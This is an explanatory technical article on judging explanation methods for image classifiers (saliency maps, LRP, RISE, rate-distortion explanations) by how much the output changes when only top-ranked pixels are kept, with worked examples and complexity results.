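# Comparing explanations of image classifiers by output distortion at a given sparsity

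## Explanations, retained coefficients and output distortion

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "lighthouse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training on labelled images sets the weights. For a new image, the network produces a class score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

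Such a network often has millions of weights, and a person cannot tell from them why it made a prediction. An explanation of a prediction therefore identifies the parts of the image that mattered. It may be a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which gives every pixel a relevance score, or a mask, which marks what to keep with entries that are 0, 1 or in between. Sorting a heatmap's scores gives a relevance ordering, from the most relevant pixel to the least.

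Different methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). One way to choose between methods is to keep only the few parts of the image that each ranks highest, replace the rest, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. The best method by this measure is the one with the smallest change when the same amount of the image is kept.

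### The methods that recur

Eight methods appear repeatedly in these comparisons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describe most of them in more detail.

- Gradient sensitivity scores a pixel by how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in it.
- SmoothGrad averages that gradient over many noisy copies of the image.
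- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies each sum by the pixel's difference from the baseline.
- Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which gives a coarse heatmap of regions.
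- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) starts from the output score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.
- LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image and reads the relevance from that model's weights.
- SHAP approximates Shapley values, a notion from game theory: the average change in the output when a feature joins the possible combinations of the others.

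### Why looking at the heatmap is not enough

The obvious way to check an explanation is to look at it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of work on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020, found that 33% of the papers it covered offered only anecdotal evidence, while 58% used some quantitative evaluation and 22% tested explanations on human subjects.

A viewer compares the heatmap with the object in the picture, but the heatmap is supposed to describe the classifier. Suppose a network recognises dogs largely by the grass they stand on. A heatmap that neatly outlines the dog will then look better to the viewer than a correct one that highlights the grass. There are also no reference heatmaps to check against. Samek and colleagues point out that an expert could make one only by already understanding how the network classifies images.

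Adebayo and colleagues showed how misleading a heatmap's appearance can be. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. When they replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, the Guided Backprop heatmaps hardly changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no real relation between image and class to learn. Guided Backprop still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

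That is strong evidence against judging by eye, but it does not rank the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two unrelated noise maps are never similar. They also measured how covering image regions with blurred patches affected the output. On this measure, Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP, which do badly on the randomisation test, clearly beat three gradient-based methods.

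Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue that better overlap between a heatmap and a doctor's outline of a lesion supports a claim about location but does not show whether the classifier relies on the lesion. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, give an example from breast MRI scans. Most of their class-specific heatmaps covered the lesion in malignant cases. But when they removed image patches in order of relevance, the area under the classifier's confidence curve ranged from 0.336 for the two best methods to 0.447 for the worst, compared with 0.512 for a random order. A lower area means that confidence fell faster. The classifier was only 57% accurate, which matters less here because an explanation has to fit the model as it is, including its errors.

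### The procedure

Explanations can be tested on the classifier's own output, without a human judge. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of this test that several later comparisons build on.

1. Compute the heatmap and sort the coefficients from most to least relevant, breaking ties at random.
2. Keep the top *k* coefficients at their original values.
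3. Replace all the others.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the squared difference between its output and the original output.
5. If the replacement values are random, draw new ones several times and average. Then average over many images.
6. Repeat for each *k*, and plot the result.

A coefficient is one of the numbers that represent the image. In the simplest case it is a pixel value, but it can also be a weight in a transform such as the wavelet transform, which writes the image as a weighted sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions. The tester alters these weights and converts them back into an image before running the classifier. The replacement values can be a constant such as black, random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or inpainting, where a second model generates plausible content. Some studies use more than one type of replacement. *Learn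 to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method for photographs, averages its scores over black, mean-valued and blurred replacements.

Write *f*(x) for the classifier's output on the original image x, S for the set of coefficients kept, and y for the altered image. The distortion of S is the expected squared difference

D(S) = E[(*f*(x) − *f*(y))²],

where the expectation E runs over the random replacement values. Macdonald and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front, which halves every number and changes no ranking. A mask with values between 0 and 1 fits the same definition. Each coefficient h then becomes s·h + (1 − s)·v, where s is the mask's entry and v the replacement, so that an entry of 0.7 gives a blend of 70% original and 30% replacement. A rate-distortion explanation, or RDE, is a mask that an optimiser has adjusted until it gives low distortion while retaining few coefficients.

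The output *f* may be the class score or the class probability, and distortions measured on the two scales are not comparable. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, note that adding a constant to all scores does not change the softmax probabilities. If an alteration raises every score by 5, the distortion of the probability is 0, while the distortion of the score is 25.

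The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory of lossy data compression. Rate is the amount of data needed to transmit the compressed description, distortion is the error in what the receiver reconstructs, and the theory gives the smallest rate that keeps this error within a set limit. Macdonald and colleagues treat the retained coefficients as the compressed description and the change in the classifier's output as the error. Plotting distortion against the number or share of coefficients retained gives a rate-distortion curve. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses the terms similarly for explanations of a network's internal activity, with the number of active units as the rate.

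The analogy with rate-distortion theory is loose. Rate is measured here by the number of retained coefficients rather than bits, which leaves out the bits needed to specify which coefficients were retained. Distortion is measured at the classifier's output rather than in the image, so an altered image can look nothing like the original and still have zero distortion.

### An example with four inputs

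For example, a classifier could score an image with four entries a, b, c and d as 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0d. The original image is (1, 1, 1, 1), so its score is 1. Each replaced entry becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance.

Suppose the test keeps only a. Since d has no weight, only the four equally likely cases for b and c matter. The score falls by 0, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, and the squares of these drops, 0, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, average 0.095. The upper half of this table gives the same calculation for every number of retained entries. The lower half repeats it with zeros as the replacement.

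| Replacement | Order of relevance | Keep 0 | Keep 1 | Keep 2 | Keep 3 | Keep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 at random | a, b, c, d | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 at random | d, c, b, a | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Zeros | a, b, c, d | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Zeros | d, c, b, a | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 |

The order a, b, c, d follows the true weights, and its distortion drops fastest. The reverse order retains d first, which does not reduce the distortion. For some other pairs of orderings, which one is better depends on how many entries the test keeps. Under random replacement, the order a, d, b, c gives distortions of 0.095, 0.095 and 0.02 for one, two and three entries, while the order b, c, a, d gives 0.195, 0.125 and 0. The curves cross between two and three entries, so a comparison has to state its rate.

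Distortion depends on how the discarded entries are replaced as well as on the explanation. With the same classifier and explanation, keeping only a gives a distortion of 0.095 under random replacement, 0.25 when the other entries are set to zero, and 0.0625 when each is set to its average, 0.5. The difference between 0.095 and 0.0625 is the variance of the output under random replacement, because expected squared distortion is the squared difference between the original output and the average altered output, plus the variance of the altered outputs.

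Even the ranking can depend on the replacement values. If the image is instead (0, 1, 1, 1), replacing a with zero changes nothing, so with zero replacement, keeping only b gives a distortion of 0.04 and keeping only a gives 0.25. With random replacement, keeping only a, only b or only c gives the same distortion, 0.095. The same problem arises when a test paints pixels black in a photograph that already has black pixels.

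The replacement can also either depend on the features the test keeps or ignore them, as the coin flips above do. Suppose that b always equals a in real images. A replacement that respected this would restore b whenever the test kept a, and the distortion of keeping only a on the original image (1, 1, 1, 1) would fall from 0.095 to 0.02. Sarpong and Commey distinguish these two conventions, which agree in general only if the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution has meaning only relative to such assumptions and that studies should report them.

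### Sufficient evidence and necessary evidence

Retaining only a set of coefficients tests whether the set is sufficient for the output, while deleting only that set tests whether it is necessary. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, show with a very small model that the two tests can give different answers. The output is the larger of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 (a logical OR), and a third input x₃ has no effect. When all three inputs are 1, setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient because it can produce the output alone. If the model instead computes a logical AND of x₁ and x₂, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

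This affects the scoring of heatmaps. On the OR model, a deletion test that sets inputs to zero, most relevant first, cannot distinguish the order x₃, x₂, x₁ from x₁, x₃, x₂, because in both cases the output stays at 1 for two steps and drops at the third. A retention test can distinguish them, since keeping x₁ preserves the output and keeping x₃ does not. However, the retention test cannot distinguish x₁, x₃, x₂ from x₁, x₂, x₃, because x₁ alone preserves the output, while the deletion test can. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. For example, a picture of two dogs is still a picture of a dog when one of them is removed.

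When Wang and colleagues scored common explanation methods on image classifiers, some did better on necessity and others on sufficiency, and none was always best at both. If one method beats another in a deletion test, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will do so in a retention test. The order of removal therefore also matters, because removing the most relevant pixels first tests necessity, while removing the least relevant first keeps the top-ranked pixels until last, which makes it a retention test.

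*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity precisely. A set S is sufficient, up to a tolerance ε, if the average output with S kept and the rest replaced is within ε of the original output. It is necessary, up to ε, if replacing S brings the average output within ε of the output when everything is replaced. In the OR model, with zeros as the replacement, {x₁} is sufficient but not necessary, and {x₁, x₂} is both. Low distortion guarantees sufficiency because the gap between the original output and the average altered output cannot exceed the square root of D(S). It does not guarantee necessity, since the discarded part of the image may contain duplicate evidence.

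### Off-distribution images

The four-input score is a fixed formula, equally valid for every combination of values, but a trained network's output may change simply because an image is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images it was trained on. Testers can create such images when they try to remove pixels. The network needs a number at every position, so, as Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) stress in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a tester can only replace a pixel, not delete it. An image with 5% of its pixels scattered over a black field, for example, resembles nothing in an ordinary collection of photographs. Kolek and colleagues describe the risk as evaluating the model in regions that training left undeveloped.

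D(S) can be high because the replacement removed evidence the classifier relied on, or because it produced an image on which the classifier behaves erratically. D(S) does not distinguish between these causes. Sridhar and colleagues call the systematic part of the second effect "missingness bias", and measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on clean images and on images with randomly chosen parts replaced. The two causes are probably hardest to separate at the low rates where sparse explanations are compared, because the test then replaces nearly the whole image.

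## Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

The most common tests of a heatmap remove pixels from the image in order of relevance and record how the class score falls. Researchers call this pixel flipping because the first version worked on binary images and switched each pixel to its opposite value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) extended the test to colour photographs and introduced a summary score in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*.

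### The area over the perturbation curve

Their test divides the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranks the squares by the heatmap. It then fills them with random colours one at a time, most relevant first, and runs the classifier after each step. Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after *k* squares, and L for the number of steps. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

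AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ ( *f*(x⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. AOPC is the average drop in the class score, so higher is better. For the four-input classifier above, 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0d, with zeros as the replacement and two steps, the order a, b, c, d gives drops of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and an AOPC of 0.43. The reverse order gives drops of 0, 0 and 0.2 and an AOPC of 0.07.

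Samek and colleagues used two classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other to recognise scenes in MIT Places. They tested the first on 5,040 ImageNet images, and the second on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene collection. Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so the 100 steps altered 15.7% of it. They repeated the random filling ten times.

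The study compared gradient sensitivity, LRP and deconvolution, which projects the output back through the network's filters while discarding negative signals. The baseline was a random order of squares. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three image sets, and deconvolution came second. The paper plots these scores but does not tabulate them. On SUN397, gradient sensitivity did worse than the random order, but on MIT Places, with the same classifier, it started clearly above the random order. The authors attribute this to SUN397 images being unlike the classifier's training images.

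The study does give heatmap file sizes as a secondary measure, since noisy heatmaps compress badly. In Samek, Binder and colleagues' 2015 preprint of the same work, the average PNG file is 154 to 155 kB for LRP, 164 to 167 kB for deconvolution and 177 to 183 kB for gradient sensitivity. These sizes match the AOPC ranking but support it only weakly, because a heatmap with little noise can still be wrong about the classifier.

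The researchers who ran this comparison had also developed LRP. They reply that AOPC does not use LRP's rule for distributing relevance, and a variant of LRP still ranked first when they changed the squares to 1, 3, 5 or 19 pixels a side. Deconvolution came second, ahead of gradient sensitivity, only with squares of 9 or 19 pixels a side. They explain that the networks' filters are 11 pixels wide and deconvolution heatmaps largely depict filters, so only a large square destroys what such a heatmap has marked.

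### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed a pair of scores and a heatmap method of the same name. The method hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class probability each time. A pixel's relevance is the average probability over the trials in which it stayed visible.

To compute the deletion score, the tester starts from the full image and sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step, most relevant first, until none are left. The tester records the probability of the predicted class at each step and plots it against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order until the image is complete. A larger area is better for insertion.

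Deletion replaces pixels with a constant because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Insertion starts from a blurred image because restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as when an oval patch looks like a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score.

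Petsiuk and colleagues reported these results on the ImageNet validation images for ResNet50 and VGG16. The sliding-window method covers one block of the image at a time and measures the effect.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
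| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE scores best in all four columns, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and sliding window. Its lead over LIME is smallest on VGG16 deletion, at 0.0034, where the standard deviation of its own score over three runs is 0.0025. RISE also used more computation, with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME. It ranks pixels by the class probability on partly hidden images, which is close to what the insertion score measures, so its success on insertion is not very surprising.

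Later comparisons found less agreement between the two scores. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which used 100 ImageNet images, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP, but LRP had the best deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the two scores can differ because a heatmap that picks out a few decisive spots makes the classifier's score fall quickly during deletion, while a more spread-out one restores useful secondary information during insertion. Computing that paper's own heatmaps on finer grids improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

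The same paper prefers deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) stops deletion at 15% of the pixels for a similar reason. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), insertion gives the best scores to heatmaps that bring the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. As noted earlier, tests of sparse explanations cannot avoid unfamiliar images.

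### How the scores relate to distortion

After *k* insertions, the image has the heatmap's top *k* pixels at their original values and blur everywhere else, so insertion is close to the retention test described earlier. The 2019 test by Macdonald and colleagues starts from a random image rather than a blurred one. Let p be the original class probability and pₖ the probability after *k* insertions. Insertion averages pₖ over all *k*, while the distortion at *k* is (p − pₖ)². On a single image, if pₖ never rises above p, the heatmap with the higher pₖ at a given *k* also has the lower distortion.

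Insertion and squared distortion rank heatmaps differently when the score rises above its value for the full image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. One heatmap's top pixels cover only the dog, and with the cat blurred the probability rises to 0.95. Another heatmap's top pixels include part of the cat, and the probability stays at 0.6. Insertion ranks the first heatmap higher, while squared distortion ranks the second higher because its distortion is 0, compared with (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225 for the first. The first heatmap is better if the purpose is to locate evidence for "dog", and the second is better if the purpose is to reproduce what the classifier did with this image, including its uncertainty.

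Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight such criteria into one notation. Insertion averages s(x′), the class score of the altered image, while AOPC averages the signed drop s(x) − s(x′). A third criterion, the prediction gap on unimportant features, alters everything outside the top-ranked set and averages −|s(x) − s(x′)|, so it penalises a change in either direction, as squared distortion does.

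Squaring can also change which method scores better when a study averages over images. If one method loses 0.2 of the class probability on each of two images, its average loss is 0.2 and its average distortion is 0.04. If another loses nothing on the first image and 0.38 on the second, its average loss is 0.19 and its average distortion is 0.072. The second method therefore scores better on insertion but worse on distortion.

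Deletion tests necessity, so it is less closely related to distortion at a given sparsity than insertion is. A good deletion score means that keeping only the pixels outside the top *k* gives high distortion.

### Curves that cross

The area under a curve combines all levels of sparsity into one number. The following made-up insertion curves are for two methods, A and B, on an image whose original class probability is 0.9.

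| Pixels restored | Score, A | Score, B | Distortion, A | Distortion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points, the area under both curves is 0.62. But A is clearly better for someone who wants to keep 20% of the pixels, and B for someone who wants to keep 60%. If B's score at 60% were 0.90, its area would be 0.63 and it would rank higher than A, even though its distortion at 20% would still be more than twice A's.

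The problem is worst for very sparse explanations. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the first 5% of the pixels can contribute at most 0.05 to the area. RISE leads LIME by 0.033 in ResNet50 insertion, but we cannot tell from this difference alone whether the lead arose among the first 5% of the pixels or much later.

Real curves can also fall steeply and then flatten. In a later review of explanation methods, Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on VGG16 and ResNet50, using inpainting to replace the pixels. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve then levelled off, while LRP and a method that occludes patches removed the evidence steadily. After 10% of the pixels had been replaced in the order given by Integrated Gradients, an image of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog had lost most of its class score but looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude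 that Integrated Gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead the classifier. The method had identified the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that made the image a dog.

### Do the tests treat pixels as independent?

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, object that pixel flipping assumes each pixel contributes separately to the score. This assumption holds only for linear additive models, such as the four-input example. In a neural network, the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others remain.

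The deletion test can favor a less accurate heatmap. Suppose the score is 0.6·x₁x₂ + 0.4·x₃, all three inputs equal 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so a heatmap that reports them exactly ranks x₃ first. Deleting x₃ and then x₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 and then 0. A less accurate heatmap that ranks x₁ first and x₃ second gets a better result, because the score falls to 0.4 and then 0. After x₁ is deleted, deleting x₂ has no effect, although the two inputs matter equally.

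Retention has a related difficulty. The best single input to keep is x₃, with a score of 0.4, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, with 0.6. An ordering that starts with x₃ also has x₃ in its top two, so no relevance ordering can be best at both sizes. A heatmap may therefore do worse than the best set at some rate only because it ranks the inputs in a single order.

Defenders can reply that measuring distortion does not require assuming that pixels are independent. The classifier runs on the whole altered image, so the distortion of a set includes every interaction among its pixels. Independence is assumed when someone reads the drop at one step as the contribution of one pixel, but not when a comparison states only how well the top 5% preserve the output. Removing squares instead of single pixels also removes some neighbouring pixels together. An explanation method can itself allow for interactions.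 *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) chooses each pixel for its joint effect with those already chosen, and evaluates the result with insertion curves. In the worst case, the number of classifier runs this requires grows with the square of the number of pixels.

This reply answers the objection for fixed sets, but it is less effective against a second form of the objection, which concerns correlations in the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear model with two correlated inputs. The second is a suppressor, which carries no information about the class by itself but which the model uses to cancel noise in the first. Pixel flipping assigns importance to the suppressor. This is a fault if the explanation should identify features related to the class, but it is correct if the explanation should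 describe what the model uses, which is the purpose of the tests discussed here.

The most damaging evidence comes from experiments in which Wang and Wang replaced pixels in ImageNet images with zeros or random noise. At first, a random order lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM's order. Because random pixels are scattered while Grad-CAM marks compact regions, they separated the effect of location from that of scatter by taking a larger set of Grad-CAM's top pixels and removing pixels from it at random. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one. The score therefore depends on how the removed pixels are arranged as well as on how informative they are, and methods that scatter their top pixels, such as gradient sensitivity, gain an advantage that has little to do with explaining the prediction. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on altered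 images.

Wang and Wang also advise against measuring the drop in accuracy instead of the drop in class score. A pixel can support the correct class and a rival class equally strongly, so that removing it leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Deletion and insertion remain standard metrics, and some researchers now optimise for them. The method in *Learn to Rank* trains on smooth approximations of the two scores. Good results on these scores show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations are better than those from methods that weren't optimised for them.

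Several studies report scores at particular points on the curve, in addition to or instead of the full area. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which explains the answers of a model that takes both images and text, reports scores at 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On one set of captioned photographs, its deletion score was lower than the runner-up's by 5.46%, 4.77% and 2.57% at these points, so its advantage shrank as more pixels were deleted. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) adds the insertion score at 50% of the image and the highest score anywhere on the curve. Using the highest score makes overshooting an explicit goal, which is reasonable in the paper's experiments on repairing wrong predictions but takes the evaluation further from measuring distortion.

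Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, because the settings differ. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses blur for both deletion and insertion, contrary to the advice in *RISE*. *DEX-AR* (2026) tracks perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low insertion area and a high deletion area are good. *DAVE* (2026) counts a flatter deletion curve as better, which makes sense if the least relevant pixels are deleted first. Even with identical settings, the same confidence may correspond to different probabilities in two classifiers, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) normalises the areas before comparing models.

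Some recent work also questions what can be concluded from such rankings. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that insertion, deletion and two related tests often rank methods differently, and that a deliberately absurd heatmap method called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing metrics. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) stopped pixel flipping after 5% of the pixels, which suits sparse explanations better than a full curve. On 100 ImageNet images, LRP and SmoothGrad tied at a median area of 4.81, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 5.03. LRP did best on this test with a smoothing parameter of 0.3, but 0.04 did best on their own measure, which combines an explanation's stability with its sensitivity to the class. They advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any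 single evaluation.

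## The rate-distortion test on MNIST and STL-10

Insertion and deletion areas combine all levels of sparsity into one number. Macdonald and colleagues instead ask how few pixels an explanation can keep if the output may change only by a set amount. In their 2019 paper, they use this question to define relevance, derive rate-distortion explanation (RDE) from that definition, and compare RDE with seven other methods on handwritten digits and photographs.

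### The rate-distortion function

Write |S| for the number of coefficients in a set S. The rate-distortion function is

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε },

the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. For the four-input classifier 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0d with random replacement, R(0.1) is 1, because keeping a alone leaves a distortion of 0.095. R(0.05) is 2 and R(0.01) is 3, since the best pair still leaves 0.02.

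Every heatmap gives an upper bound on this function. If the top 40 pixels of some heatmap leave a distortion of 0.01, then R(0.01) is at most 40, however the heatmap was produced. A heatmap's curve can therefore touch the curve of R but never pass below it. *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) describes a heatmap as a greedy way to calculate R, because it adds pixels in a fixed order instead of searching for the best set at each size.

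Nobody knows how to compute the true R for a neural network and a realistic image, so a comparison can't plot it beside the heatmaps' curves to show how far even the best method is from the optimum.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that even a clever algorithm is unlikely to make this kind of search practical in the worst case. The number of choices alone doesn't show this, because an algorithm might not need to try them all.

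Their theorem concerns classifiers whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, where a fair coin flip sets each replaced input. The squared change in the output is either 0 or 1, so D(S) is the probability that the output changes. They call a set δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ. Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ with ½ ≤ δ < 1.

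NP^PP combines two classes of problems, NP and PP. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even when finding one seems to require a long search. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true, where the computer may have to count a huge number of cases. In an NP^PP problem, checking a single candidate can require solving a PP problem. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Here, choosing the set is the NP part and computing its distortion is the PP part.

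The proof starts from a problem known to be NP^PP-complete: deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's first *k* variables makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the others. Wäldchen and colleagues translate this into a question about relevant inputs. The translation is difficult because the original problem allows any values for the first *k* variables, while an explanation only specifies which inputs keep the values they already have.

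They get round this by giving each of the first *k* variables a twin. In the image to be explained, the original has the value 0 and the twin has the value 1, so keeping the original sets the variable to 0 and keeping the twin sets it to 1. An added part of the formula makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability whenever an original and its twin differ. These cases contribute exactly one half, so they cannot change which output has the majority. Further additions move the threshold from ½ to δ and ensure that including other inputs in the set brings no benefit. A fast method for finding small relevant sets would then solve the original problem too.

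Two kinds of approximation could make the task easier. One is to estimate the distortion by sampling. If it is enough to distinguish sets that preserve the output with probability at least δ from sets that do so with probability below δ − γ, then 2 ln 3/γ² random samples, rounded up (220 for γ = 0.1), give the right answer at least two times in three. Repeating the test reduces the error. Sampling therefore removes most of the difficulty in the PP part of the problem.

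The other option is to accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest, but this does not help in the worst case. Keeping all d inputs is trivially within a factor d of the best answer. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is false. With α = ½, the theorem rules out a guarantee of √d times the smallest size, and with a small α it rules out factors only slightly better than keeping everything. The theorem holds even with the probability gap γ.

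To prove this, they build a classifier around a logical formula. It outputs 1 if either the formula is true or every input in a long extra block equals 1. Each variable of the formula is the AND of many copies, so it is almost certainly 0 unless its copies are kept at their original value of 1. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, keeping a small set of copies is enough to preserve the output. Otherwise, only the long block can preserve it, so the set must be large. The block can be made so long that even a very crude approximation would distinguish the two cases, and so decide whether the formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

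These results apply to neural networks because networks of moderate size can reproduce such logical circuits, but they do not show that typical image classifiers are this difficult. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that they analyse the worst case and that people regularly solve practical instances of hard optimisation problems. For decision trees, however, the same decision problem is only in NP, according to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), because the distortion of a given set is then easy to calculate. For image networks, the theorems justify using a heuristic, but they also mean that a low curve in a comparison is not guaranteed to be close to R.

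### From sets to masks

RDE replaces the choice between keeping and discarding a pixel with a mask s whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The sum of the entries, written ‖s‖₁, takes the place of the number of pixels. An optimiser then looks for the mask that minimises

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁,

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of keeping more of the image. Kolek and colleagues trace the idea of optimising a mask to earlier work by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who searched either for a small deletion that destroys the class score or for a large one that leaves it intact. RDE follows the second approach. It looks for a set of pixels that is sufficient together, and its entries do not estimate what each pixel contributes alone.

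In the four-input example, with D defined without the factor ½, λ = 0.05 gives the mask (1, 0.78, 0, 0) and λ = 0.1 gives (1, 0.22, 0, 0). Both masks exclude d, which has no effect on the score, and c, because including it would reduce the distortion by less than it would add to the sparsity penalty. A user can make the mask sparser by raising λ, but can't tell beforehand how sparse it will be.

### Estimating distortion without sampling

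The optimiser must evaluate D(s) for many masks. Sampling would require many runs of the network for each mask, so Macdonald and colleagues calculate an approximation directly. They need only the mean and variance of the altered outputs, since these determine the expected squared distortion.

The calculation begins at the pixels. If a replacement value has mean m and variance σ², the altered pixel has mean s·x + (1 − s)·m and variance (1 − s)²σ², which is zero when the pixel is fully retained (s = 1). Macdonald and colleagues use Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise for the replacements, with means and variances estimated from the training images.

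Each layer first computes weighted sums. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. If the inputs are uncorrelated, its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The layer then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the result is

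σ·φ(μ/σ) + μ·F(μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and F its cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the ReLU's output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

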